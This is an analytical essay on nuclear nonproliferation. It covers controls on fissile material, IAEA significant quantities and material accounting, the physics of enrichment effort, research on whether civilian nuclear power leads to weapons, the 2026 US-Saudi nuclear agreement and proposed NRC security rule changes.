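Nobody can cause a nuclear explosion without several kilograms of highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Governments could therefore guard that material strictly and leave most other nuclear technology alone, including power stations. This gives supporters of the two-part position a clearer line than a list of harms does, because they can see where to stop an attack without knowing how likely one is. But it justifies only the strict controls on material. Guarding plutonium doesn't prevent meltdowns, so anyone who wants lighter reactor licensing still has to show that accidents are tolerable or that insurance and lawsuits can deal with them.

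### Bostrom's "easy nukes"

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a world in which this strategy would fail. In that world, Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. This method doesn't work in reality, but Szilard could not have known that in advance.

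Bostrom then considers what the American government could do. It could ban nuclear physics outside secure laboratories, but it could not explain the ban without giving away the secret, and scientists abroad would eventually make the same discovery. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some, and no society could give up metal. After explosions had destroyed a few cities, governments might try anyway, using paid informers, police raids and constant digital monitoring. Bostrom concludes that "we were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard".

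To control the material in that world, a regulator would have to license everyone who owned a window. Controls on plutonium are workable because plutonium is difficult to produce. Destructiveness alone cannot explain why they work, since the bomb in that world would be as destructive as a real one.

Most of the cost of building the first nuclear bombs came from producing the material. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in today's money, and more than four-fifths of that went to the sites that produced uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bombs, took about 4%. The difficulty has little to do with the amount of energy a bomb releases. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) calculates that a one-kiloton explosion releases about as much energy as $50,000 of wholesale electricity.

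Nielsen warns against assuming that no easier method exists because nobody has stumbled on one. People who understand the physics can search deliberately for a dangerous combination, while in nature combinations arise at random. The economist Robin Hanson is less worried. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on Overcoming Bias, he says he has yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, and he warns against basing policy on extreme cases. His objection counts against preparing for "easy nukes" with mass surveillance, but it does not affect the narrower lesson about plutonium, which requires no forecast.

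### Six conditions

Controlling an input works best if the input is necessary, scarce, hard to make, detectable, countable and of little use to ordinary people and companies. Uranium and plutonium meet some of these conditions better than others. The same conditions would apply to controls on AI chips or trained models.

| Condition | Uranium | Plutonium |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Yes, unless the bomb maker has plutonium | Yes, unless the bomb maker has highly enriched uranium |
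| Scarce | Only when highly enriched | Yes, once separated from used fuel |
| Hard to make | Yes, though centrifuges have made it easier | Yes, it takes a reactor and a reprocessing plant |
| Detectable | Poorly, since it is weakly radioactive and enrichment plants can be small | Better |
| Countable | Very well in finished fuel, less well as gas or powder | Very well in finished fuel, poorly in a reprocessing plant |
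| Little needed by ordinary users | Yes if highly enriched, no if low-enriched | Mostly, though a few countries recycle it as fuel |

Either material is enough for a weapon, so a government has to control both. A few rarer substances might also work. The IAEA counts uranium-233 alongside plutonium, and since 1999 it has monitored trade in neptunium and americium, which its statute does not class as special fissionable material.

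"Scarce" here means that the material has few owners. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimates that the world has roughly 1,200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and more than 500 tonnes of separated plutonium. Governments that already have nuclear weapons own most of it. Natural uranium, by contrast, is about as common in the Earth's crust as tin, and mining companies sell tens of thousands of tonnes a year.

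Plutonium is much easier to detect than uranium. Figures from the National Academies imply that weapon-grade plutonium gives off about 600 times the gamma dose of weapon-grade uranium, and about 37,000 times as many neutrons per gram. In *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, the physicist John Holdren also describes reprocessing, which separates plutonium from spent fuel, as more demanding, more dangerous and harder to conceal than enrichment.

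Ordinary users need less highly enriched uranium every year. According to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project, Norway is diluting its remaining stock, and Belgium is reducing civilian use where it can afford to. A few research reactors, such as the one in Missouri, still need highly enriched uranium. Nearly every power reactor runs on low-enriched uranium, so ordinary users cannot do without that material.

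### Significant quantities

The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded".

| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 |
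| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes |
| Depleted uranium | 20 tonnes |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

The figures allow for losses during processing. The IAEA also estimates how long a country would need to turn each material into metal parts for a weapon, assuming it had prepared everything else. The estimate is days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three months for the same materials in used fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors therefore need to check a store of plutonium metal much more often than a store of fresh reactor fuel.

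A significant quantity is often mistaken for the minimum needed for a bomb. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Energy Department uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If the IAEA adopted 4 kg, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money. The official threshold partly reflects what member governments will pay for. Moore concludes that the system arguably has a "hole" if someone could divert enough material for a weapon without reaching the threshold.

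These figures also show why the quantity of plutonium in used fuel offers little protection. Plutonium makes up only about 1% of a power reactor's used fuel, but a large reactor discharges about 20 tonnes of fuel a year, which contains 200 kg of plutonium, or 25 significant quantities. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that power reactors are not a major threat because a country would need a very long time to accumulate enough plutonium at that concentration, but the real obstacle is reprocessing the fuel to separate the plutonium.

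### Accounting for plutonium

Plant operators account for material much as a shop accounts for stock. They add what arrived to what they had, subtract what left, and compare the result with what they can measure in the plant. Inspectors call the difference "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = (beginning inventory + additions − removals) − ending inventory

Suppose a small reprocessing plant starts the year with 50 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg in used fuel and ships out 790 kg.

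Plutonium that should be there: 50 + 800 − 790 = 60 kg

Plutonium that staff measure: 57 kg

MUF: 60 − 57 = 3 kg

The missing 3 kg might be stuck in the pipes, might have been stolen, or might never have existed, because operators can only estimate how much plutonium arrives in used fuel. The IAEA expects the overall measurement error at a plutonium reprocessing plant to have a standard deviation of about 1%. For 800 kg, that is about 8 kg, so measurement error alone could easily explain a 3 kg difference.

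The same error could hide a serious theft. If inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want a 95% chance of noticing a real loss, the loss has to be at least about 3.3 standard deviations. In this plant that is 26 kg, more than three significant quantities. Taking a balance every month would help, since the error on a month's 67 kg might be only 0.7 kg and a sudden loss of 8 kg would stand out. Someone who took a little each month would be harder to catch, so inspectors also use seals and cameras.

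Accounting is far easier at a conventional reactor. The fuel arrives in numbered assemblies that inspectors can count, and the IAEA expects the MUF to be zero. This supports the two-part position, because critics most want to cut back licensing for the plants where material is easiest to track. The support is weaker for Devanney's own molten-salt design, because inspectors would have to measure its liquid fuel, as they measure material in a reprocessing plant.

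Inspectors need access to nuclear material, however accurate their measurements are. Iran stopped admitting them to its main nuclear sites after Israel and the United States bombed its facilities in June 2025. In November 2026 the IAEA still could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium and 8,599.6 kg of less enriched material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). The highly enriched uranium, at 60%, contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (2026) reports that inspectors did visit the Bushehr power plant in September, so they could check the reactor there but not the material that most worried them.

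### Permission in advance for material

Controls on fissile material also require permission in advance. The NRC requires a licence for every civilian use of HALEU, and a company that wants plutonium must satisfy the agency before it receives any. The company cannot skip this approval by buying insurance against theft. A supporter of the two-part position therefore cannot object to licensing itself, only to what the NRC licenses and how it decides.

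There is a good reason to treat material licences and reactor licences differently. Material thresholds are set in grams and kilograms, so a company can work out its own category. A reactor licence depends on judgements about thousands of components, and a cautious reviewer can ask for more on any of them.

But material licensing has some of the same faults. The phrase "high assurance", which the Breakthrough Institute wanted to remove from the security rules, is no more precise than "as low as reasonably achievable". Officials get no more credit for a new fuel factory than for a new power station. If critics are right about the NRC's incentives, they should expect it to overregulate plutonium too. They can reasonably accept that overregulation, because society loses little when someone is denied plutonium.

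Regulators also cannot track the material while ignoring reactors, since reactors make plutonium. Under the IAEA's current reporting rule, countries under full safeguards must send the agency design information as soon as they decide to build a nuclear facility. The IAEA has no power to refuse a permit. It uses the information to plan how to track the fuel, not to assess safety matters such as whether the pumps are reliable. A country that abolished safety licensing could therefore still follow this rule, and would have to if it wanted to comply with the treaty.

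### How much enrichment is enough

For uranium, the line between reactor fuel and bomb material is a matter of degree, so regulators can't simply guard one side of it. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in "separative work", the amount of sorting of uranium-235 from uranium-238 that a plant has to do. One kilogram of separative work is a separative work unit, or SWU. For many enrichment methods, the total cost is proportional to the separative work.

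An enrichment plant takes in feed (F) and turns it into product (P) and waste (W), all in kilograms of uranium. Each has its own fraction of uranium-235, written x. MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001) gives the standard formula, which is easier to read if V(x) stands for the part that repeats:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

Separative work = P × V(product) + W × V(waste) − F × V(feed)

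Take natural uranium at 0.711% and waste at 0.3%. To make 1 kg of uranium at 5%, the plant needs 11.44 kg of feed and leaves 10.44 kg of waste:

F = (0.05 − 0.003) ÷ (0.00711 − 0.003) = 11.44 kg

Separative work = 2.650 + (10.44 × 5.771) − (11.44 × 4.869) = 7.2 SWU

Making 1 kg of uranium enriched to 90% takes 193 SWU. A plant that started with 5% material would need 19.1 kg of it, and enriching that much to 5% already took 19.1 × 7.2 = 137 SWU, or 71% of the total. The table repeats the calculation for other enrichment levels.

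| Enrichment | SWU per kg | Amount needed to make 1 kg at 90% | SWU already done | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (ordinary reactor fuel) | 7.2 | 19.1 kg | 137 | 71% |
| 19.75% (upper end of HALEU) | 37.8 | 4.6 kg | 174 | 90% |
| 60% (Iran's most enriched stock) | 125 | 1.5 kg | 188 | 98% |
| 90% | 193 | 1 kg | 193 | 100% |

*A Little Enrichment Goes a Long Way* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2019) explains the pattern with coloured gumballs. Out of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. Reaching 5% uranium-235 means removing 860 of the other atoms. Reaching 20% means removing another 105, and reaching 90% means removing only 27 more. Most of the effort goes into the first step because there is so much more uranium to process.

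The effort needed to enrich uranium therefore does not jump at the legal boundary of 20%. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the boundary matters because about 90% of the work is done by then, but the same reasoning would count against ordinary fuel, for which 71% of the work is already done. A better reason is that a weapon made from uranium enriched to around 20% would need an impractically large mass, as Holdren notes. The dispute over HALEU is about how much protection this gives just below 20%.

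The boundary is more useful against thieves than against governments. Someone who steals 5% fuel has no way to enrich it further, so the remaining 29% of the work is a real barrier. A government with its own centrifuges can do that work. Holdren estimates that fuelling one large reactor takes about 146,000 SWU a year. One significant quantity of uranium at 90% takes about 5,400 SWU, so a plant big enough for a single reactor could instead produce about 27 significant quantities a year. To stop a government from making a bomb, other countries have to control or closely watch the enrichment plant as well as the uranium.

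One way to control the material is to enrich uranium in only a few places and supply fuel from there. Russia provides the fuel for Bushehr and takes it back after use, so Iran does not need an enrichment plant to run that reactor. Bostrom suggests a similar arrangement for biology, in which a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that customers don't own the machines. Devanney would object that countries without their own enrichment depend on fuel suppliers who might cut them off.

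### The Khan network and smaller plants

Enrichment plants used to be almost impossible to hide. During the Second World War, the United States built a plant half a mile long at Oak Ridge to push uranium gas through porous barriers. Plants of that type used around twenty times as much electricity as modern centrifuges for the same work. By Holdren's figures, a centrifuge plant that fuels one large reactor draws about 2 megawatts, as much as one or two thousand American homes. A plant for a small weapons programme would need far less.

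Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, showed that centrifuge technology could also spread. In the 1970s he worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the European enrichment company. He took home centrifuge designs and a list of suppliers, and Pakistan used them to make highly enriched uranium for weapons. From the late 1980s his network sold designs and equipment to Iran, North Korea and Libya. It bought parts from workshops in several countries, and some of the makers may not have known what the parts were for. In October 2003, American and British intelligence agencies had a ship bound for Libya diverted to Italy, where officials found thousands of centrifuge parts made in Malaysia.

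Libya gave up its programme two months later. It had also bought drawings of a weapon but had not produced any highly enriched uranium. This is good evidence that getting the material remained the main constraint, even for a government with oil money and an illegal supplier. Iran is evidence that this constraint can weaken. Its engineers built their first centrifuges from the network's designs, kept a large plant at Natanz secret until an exile group exposed it in 2002, and later built another inside a mountain near Qom. In November 2026 inspectors still did not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, according to Infobae's *La agencia atómica de la ONU instó a Irán a permitir el* (2026).

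Exporting countries responded to this problem by controlling equipment. Since the 1970s they have kept "trigger lists" of items that a supplier may export only if the buyer accepts IAEA safeguards on the material involved. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also lists "dual-use" goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. The Institute for Energy and Environmental Research, a group critical of nuclear power, warned that more nuclear power would mean more trade in centrifuge parts and materials, which would make illegal sales harder to identify (IEER 2005). The warning is plausible, although a few large, well-monitored enrichment plants could supply many reactors without much new trade in parts.

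Laser enrichment could weaken the bottleneck further. It uses precisely tuned light to pick out uranium-235 and might need even less space than centrifuges. Bostrom advises researchers not to work on it. In 2010 the American Physical Society asked the NRC to require a study of proliferation risks before it licensed new enrichment technology. The NRC licensed a laser enrichment plant in North Carolina in 2012, which was never built, and rejected the society's request in 2013.

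As enrichment becomes easier, governments that want to keep bombs scarce have to control more of the equipment used to make weapons material. But manufacturers also use strong steel, carbon fibre and precision machine tools to make aircraft and cars. Requiring permission to buy these would affect many more companies than licensing plutonium does, and would come closer to the broad system of prior approval that supporters of the two-part position want to avoid.

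## Whether civilian nuclear power leads to nuclear weapons

About thirty countries generate nuclear electricity, and nine have nuclear weapons. Seven of those nine also run nuclear power stations, while Israel and North Korea built bombs without any. The two-part position assumes that many more countries could build reactors without more of them building bombs. These counts fit that assumption, but that may be more because exporters, inspectors and American diplomats have spent decades trying to keep power and weapons apart than because the two are naturally separate.

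### The argument that power spreads the bomb

In 1980 Amory Lovins, Hunter Lovins and Leonard Ross argued in "Nuclear Power and Nuclear Bombs", published in Foreign Affairs, that civilian nuclear trade lets a country do much of the work towards a bomb openly, because every purchase has a peaceful explanation. Without nuclear power, they argued, the ingredients of a bomb would be harder to get, and a government that sought them would be more conspicuous and would suffer more politically if caught. They thought the world could do without nuclear power because they believed efficiency and renewable energy were cheaper anyway. The essay explains how ambiguity helps a government that wants weapons, but it has no data on how often this happens.

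Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, argues that foreign help with civilian nuclear technology lowers the expected cost of a weapons programme by giving a country equipment and trained people. A government that would never have started from nothing may then be tempted when a new threat appears. He tested this with data on more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Comparing countries over time, he found that those that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to finish one, especially if they faced security threats. This applied even to help with training scientists or building research reactors, and he concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

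The main weakness of this result is that countries do not receive nuclear help at random. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, argues that suppliers tend to help their allies and the enemies of their enemies. Countries with dangerous enemies are also the most likely to want a bomb, so the danger may explain part of the apparent effect of the help. A government that already wants a bomb also has a reason to sign agreements. Controlling for past conflicts reduces this problem but can't account for a leader's private intentions.

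Four specialists responded to Fuhrmann in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). One of them, Matthew Kroenig, had argued in his book *Exporting the Bomb* that the spread of weapons was linked to a narrower set of transfers, namely enrichment technology, reprocessing technology and bomb designs. If those transfers account for most of the spread, exporters could sell reactors fairly freely as long as they withheld enrichment and reprocessing technology. That would fit the two-part position much better than Fuhrmann's conclusion does.

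### Miller's test of power programmes

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, counts a country as having a nuclear power programme only if it has a power reactor in operation or under construction. He uses reactors instead of agreements because more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data had signed agreements related to nuclear power but never begun to build a power reactor. His main data run from 1954, when the Soviet Union connected the first power reactor to a grid, to 2000, with one observation per country per year.

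| Miller's comparison | With a power programme | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| The same, counting only reactors already in operation | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| Weapons programmes since 1954 that produced a weapon | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| American intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| Years of weapons work in which the country faced American sanctions | 29% | 8.9% |

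The top two rows support opposite conclusions because so few countries ever sought weapons. The 0.51% is only four new weapons programmes in 780 country-years, and the 0.17% is one programme in 592 country-years. Without Iran, which had stopped work on its power reactors by the time it began seeking weapons, the 0.51% would fall below 0.4%.

Rich industrial countries can build both reactors and bombs more easily, so most of Miller's nine statistical models controlled for such differences. In none of the nine could he distinguish the effect of having a nuclear power programme from zero, and in seven the estimate was negative. In one model that controlled for wealth and industry, countries with a power programme had 40% higher odds of starting a weapons programme in any given year, while having basic industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven.

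Miller's data are too thin to rule out a 40% increase in the chance that a country starts a weapons programme, and even that increase could matter. On a base rate of 0.2% a year, it would mean one extra programme in about 1,250 country-years, or about one every forty years if thirty more countries built reactors. The data also don't show that reactors make countries safer. Some supporters of nuclear power have used the study to claim this, and WISE International, an anti-nuclear campaign group, rightly objects.

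Miller thinks that power programmes make a bomb technically easier to build, but that two political effects cancel this out. Foreign suppliers, inspectors and visible reactors make a hidden weapons effort easier to notice. A country that relies on imported fuel and equipment also has more to lose from sanctions.

The evidence on detection is weaker than it looks. American analysts underestimated fewer weapons programmes in countries with reactors than in countries without them, but they overestimated far more (48.1% against 15.2%), so they were right only slightly more often. Power programmes seem to have made them more suspicious rather than better informed. Miller also had to rely on assessments that the government had chosen to declassify.

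Fuhrmann and Miller can both be right. Scientific training and research reactors may help a country move towards a bomb, while a full nuclear power programme adds enough scrutiny and dependence to offset that help.

### Diverted material, transferred skill and political cover

A civilian programme can help a weapons effort by supplying material, training people or giving the government an innocent explanation for what it buys. India, North Korea and Iran each relied most on a different one of these.

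For its 1974 test, India diverted plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. The United States had supplied heavy water for the reactor. India had promised both countries to use this help peacefully, but no international inspectors checked. Indian engineers separated the plutonium in their own reprocessing plant, which the government justified as part of its plans for nuclear power. They also benefited from American institutions, which had trained more than a thousand Indian scientists and engineers. None of the plutonium in the test came from a power station. Fuhrmann's broad measure includes most of this help, while Miller's includes only the power reactors that India was building at the same time.

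North Korea gained mainly skill. The Soviet Union gave it a research reactor in the 1960s and trained its scientists. In 1980 North Korea secretly began building a larger reactor at Yongbyon to make plutonium. American intelligence noticed the site in 1982 but took two more years to recognise how well the reactor was suited to making plutonium. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but didn't tell the IAEA about its reactors until 1992. By then it had probably made enough plutonium for one or two bombs. Satellite images later showed no power lines running from the reactors.

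In North Korea, power stations were mostly a bargaining chip. In 1994 the government agreed to freeze its plutonium work in return for power reactors. An American-led consortium began construction in 2002 but stopped a year later, and North Korea tested a weapon in 2006. Miller therefore counts it as a country that got the bomb without a power programme. That classification is debatable, and it affects the result considerably. If he had counted North Korea as having a power programme, 50% of weapons efforts with such a programme would have succeeded, compared with 28.5% of those without one.

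Iran used its nuclear power programme mainly as political cover. Construction of the Bushehr power plant began in 1975 and stopped during the war with Iraq, when Iran began its weapons programme. Iran did not use plutonium from Bushehr for weapons, but its plans for power reactors let it say that its centrifuge plants, developed from the Khan network's designs, were for making reactor fuel. This explanation was hard to dismiss because the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises its members access to peaceful nuclear technology. Iran still faced sanctions, which led it to accept limits on its nuclear programme in 2015.

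Strict control of material would have stopped India from using Canada's reactor for its test. It does much less to limit the spread of skills, because inspectors can't take back what scientists have learned. Political cover for a weapons programme depends on whether countries accept enrichment as a normal part of a power programme, so diplomats can reduce that cover by arranging fuel supplies from abroad and treating new enrichment plants as suspicious.

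### Japan, South Korea and the option to build

Miller lists 28 countries that had nuclear power programmes and did not pursue weapons between 1945 and 2009. Several, including Finland, Ukraine and Japan, had reason to feel threatened. But some countries in this group keep the ability to build a bomb without deciding to build one, which specialists call hedging.

Japan is the usual example. It can enrich uranium and owns roughly 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France. The 8 to 9 tonnes inside Japan are still more than 1,000 times the IAEA's "significant quantity", which is roughly enough for one bomb. The government says the plutonium is for reactor fuel, but in 1969 a Foreign Ministry paper recommended keeping the technical and economic potential to make nuclear weapons.

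Japan's nuclear power industry has also been a reason for the country not to build nuclear weapons. After North Korea's 2006 test, Japanese nuclear officials opposed even discussing a bomb because they feared it would jeopardize their plans to reprocess used fuel. American military protection and public hostility to nuclear weapons also discouraged Japan from building them, and Miller accepts that these causes are hard to separate.

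South Korea sought nuclear weapons in the 1970s, shortly before it began building power reactors. The United States threatened to cut off nuclear supplies, and Canada threatened to withhold reactors unless South Korea gave up a planned reprocessing plant. American threats to withdraw military protection probably mattered more, but South Korea needed electricity after the 1973 oil crisis, which made the threats to withhold reactors and nuclear supplies serious. It ended the weapons programme later that decade.

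South Korea is still interested in enrichment and reprocessing. WISE International notes that the country's nuclear power programme still gives it a reason to ask for reprocessing. South Korea's agreement with the United States already includes a procedure for approving uranium enrichment below 20%, and in November 2025 the Trump administration said it supported a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing there. In a 2022 poll by the Asan Institute, a South Korean research group, about 70% of respondents wanted the country to have its own nuclear weapons.

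Hedging makes Miller's result less reassuring. He cites data on 21 countries that built enrichment or reprocessing plants without acquiring weapons, 15 of which had power programmes. He replies that a country cannot start a nuclear war with an unused capability, which is true. But a country that already has the plants could build weapons quickly if it changed its mind, leaving other governments less time to respond. A study that counts only decisions to pursue a bomb will miss this risk.

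### How far the controls explain the record

If power reactors doubled the chance that a country seeks weapons, and inspections and the threat of sanctions halved it, a researcher would find countries with reactors no more likely to seek weapons than countries without them (2 × 0.5 = 1). The inspections would still be needed, because without them and the threat of sanctions, countries with reactors would be twice as likely to seek weapons.

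In Sweden, the two effects worked against each other. In the late 1940s, officials planned a power programme that would also produce plutonium for weapons. But the reactors used American heavy water, and diverting them to military use would have gone against the spirit of Sweden's agreement with the United States. By 1963, Swedish planners preferred reactors that ran on enriched uranium, which meant buying the fuel from the United States and accepting American inspections. The Americans had kept the price of this fuel low partly to encourage that choice. The power programme had become one of several reasons for Sweden to give up the bomb.

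France had no such dependence. Its officials chose power reactors that could also make good weapons plutonium without foreign supplies, and used them to produce both electricity and plutonium. The United States had not yet adopted a firm policy against the spread of weapons and did not threaten sanctions. South Africa, India and Pakistan later used their power programmes to justify plants that made bomb material. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan, but waived them when other interests seemed more important. South Africa's leaders expected sanctions to continue because of apartheid, whatever they did about weapons.

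Miller likewise wants governments to maintain or strengthen the controls. He calls the old fear that nuclear power would spread the bomb in part a "self-defeating prophecy", because it led governments to prevent what they feared. Jack Devanney would weaken several of the controls, but Miller's finding doesn't show that this would be safe. It also doesn't show how many more countries would have sought weapons without controls, because few countries had power reactors before exporters tightened their rules.

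### The agreement with Saudi Arabia

American export policy is moving away from some of these conditions. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates accepted what became known as the "gold standard", a promise never to enrich or reprocess. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* notes that Taiwan later made the same promise. Saudi Arabia once seemed willing to do something similar. A 2008 memorandum on the U.S. Department of Energy's website records the kingdom's intention to buy fuel on the world market instead of making it.

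The agreement the United States and Saudi Arabia signed in July 2026 is very different. The Arms Control Association (2026), a research group that opposes its current terms, has analysed the text.

| Subject | United Arab Emirates, 2009 | Saudi Arabia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Given up | Possible if both governments agree after a two-year study, up to 5% at first and up to 20% after another study |
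| Reprocessing | Given up | Not ruled out |
| Additional protocol | Required | Not required |
| Extra inspections | Across the country, under the protocol | Only at sites where the two countries cooperate |

At those sites, inspectors can arrive on 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there. They would not gain the protocol's power to check suspected undeclared sites elsewhere. The IAEA developed the protocol after discovering that Iraq and North Korea had evaded ordinary inspections. The text also bars the United States from sharing centrifuge designs. According to press reports, American staff might run a "black box" enrichment plant whose machines the Saudis could not examine. The reports also say that if the study rejects such a plant, Saudi Arabia could pursue enrichment without American help after ten years. Two confidential letters may settle these points.

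Saudi Arabia's stated intentions make the terms more worrying. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that the kingdom did not want a bomb but would follow "as soon as possible" if Iran built one, which is unusually open hedging. An enrichment plant would shorten the time the kingdom needed to build a bomb, especially if the plant were already enriching uranium to 20%.

Supporters of the US-Saudi deal say that Saudi Arabia could otherwise turn to Russia or China, which might impose fewer conditions. The deal could also bring tens of billions of dollars in reactor sales, according to Cyprus Mail's *US says it reaches nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026). Brookings' *Approving the US-Saudi nuclear deal while reducing proliferation risks* (2026) makes a case for accepting the deal while limiting its dangers. The Arms Control Association replies that neither Russia nor China has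 supplied enrichment technology to the kingdom. Both countries belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose non-binding rules allow such exports only to countries with the additional protocol or a comparable regional arrangement. Russia also prefers to sell customers fuel for the life of a reactor.

Miller's work supports part of the American approach. He advises against demanding the gold standard in public, because buyers can go to suppliers that don't ask for it, and he thinks exporting more would give the United States more influence. But he attributes the weak link between nuclear power and weapons to detection and to dependence on foreign fuel. Without the additional protocol, inspectors would have less chance of finding a secret plant. With its own enrichment, Saudi Arabia would have less to fear from a fuel cut-off. An agreement for reactors with imported fuel and full inspections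 would fit his evidence much better.

Congress can block the agreement only by passing a resolution and, if President Trump vetoes it, overriding the veto with a two-thirds majority in both chambers. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, reported on 3 December that the agreement would probably take effect later that month. Trump has said that cooperation depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, but the agreement contains no such condition. The Democrats, who won both chambers in November, could still make the deal harder to carry out. Other countries may ask for similar terms, and the Emirates' own agreement lets them seek changes if a neighbour gets a better deal.

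### Reactors at home and reactors for export

This evidence gives almost no reason to oppose easier reactor licensing inside the United States. Fuhrmann and Miller study why countries without nuclear weapons try to get them, and the United States already has thousands of warheads. Critics may still object to weaker safety rules or worse protection against theft, but these studies don't support those objections.

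The same reactor in a country without nuclear weapons could be used to train specialists and could give the country a reason to ask for an enrichment plant. Supporters of the two-part position can therefore cut back reactor licensing at home while keeping export controls and demanding strict terms in 123 agreements. Miller's results suggest that selling conventional reactors with imported fuel is a tolerable risk under those conditions, but they offer much less support for selling enrichment or reprocessing plants.

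Licensing reform could still affect other countries indirectly. In 2017 American companies had won export orders for only four of the roughly 60 reactors under construction worldwide. According to a Harvard Belfer Center policy brief on Miller's study, the decline in American exports weakens American influence over other countries' programmes. Cheaper American reactors might restore some of that influence. But developers may also succeed at home with designs that need HALEU or reprocess their fuel on site. Foreign buyers could then ask for the fuel plant along with the reactor, and the United States would have a good reason to refuse even if it had licensed the same design at home.

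## Where reactor deregulation reaches weapons-usable material

The rule changes that began in 2025 test the two-part position in practice. If governments can regulate reactors and bomb material separately, the United States should be able to relax its rules for power stations without relaxing those for plutonium and highly enriched uranium. The security instruction in Executive Order 14300 concerned only reactors. But in June 2026 the NRC proposed changes for both reactors and weapons-usable material, and the Energy Department is offering companies plutonium left over from the weapons programme.

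Few of these changes were final by December 2026. The planned dates in the table come from the schedule the Nuclear Innovation Alliance compiled on 1 September.

| Change | Status in December 2026 | Effect on control of weapons-usable material |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding reactors against sabotage | Proposed, final rule planned for 12 January 2027 | Little direct effect |
| Guarding Category II material, including HALEU | Proposed, same date | Tightened for new sites |
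| Exercises at Category I sites | Proposed, same date | Loosened |
| Licensing reprocessing under Part 70 | Proposed, final rule planned for 2 February 2027 | Guarding kept, production made easier |
| Exempting Energy Department pilot fuel lines | Proposed, same date | Oversight moved from the NRC to the department |
| Export requirements | Final rule planned for 27 August 2026, publication unconfirmed | Unclear |
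| Surplus plutonium for reactor fuel | Department invited applications in October 2025 | Loosened |
| Routine security inspections | NRC approved cuts in 2026 | Loosened at reactors |

### Guards at power reactors

The 253-page security proposal covers subjects from drug tests to the storage of used fuel, and *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (Nuclear News, 2026) calls it an "omnibus". The NRC estimates that the proposal would save $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on how heavily later savings are discounted. That is $45 million to $52 million a year, or roughly half a million dollars per reactor, and almost all of the savings would go to industry.

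Guards at a power station must currently prevent attackers from seriously damaging the core or sabotaging used fuel. The proposal would change the goal to preventing a radiation release that causes a dose above 25 rem (250 millisieverts) near the site, a threshold the NRC already uses to judge sites and designs. Owners who adopt the new goal would look for "achievable target sets", combinations of equipment that attackers could destroy and whose loss would cause such a release before staff could stop it.

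If an owner finds no achievable target sets, even without counting on guards or operators to step in, the reactor would be exempt from the rest of the main guarding rule. If that finding depends on guards or operators stepping in, the owner would have to keep the measures that ensure they can. A reactor with achievable target sets would need a full security programme, but the NRC would prescribe less of it. The NRC would drop the minimum of ten armed responders, cut tactical drills from four a year to two, and require each guard to join a full mock attack every three years instead of every year. With the NRC's prior approval, an owner could rely entirely on local police or other outside forces.

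In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* (2026), chairman Ho Nieh defends the changes by saying the old rules reflect "the threats and technologies of the past". Judging security by the radiation released makes some sense. About half the core melted at Three Mile Island, but nobody outside the plant is thought to have received more than about 1 millisievert. A rule against core damage also fits poorly with designs that have no conventional core.

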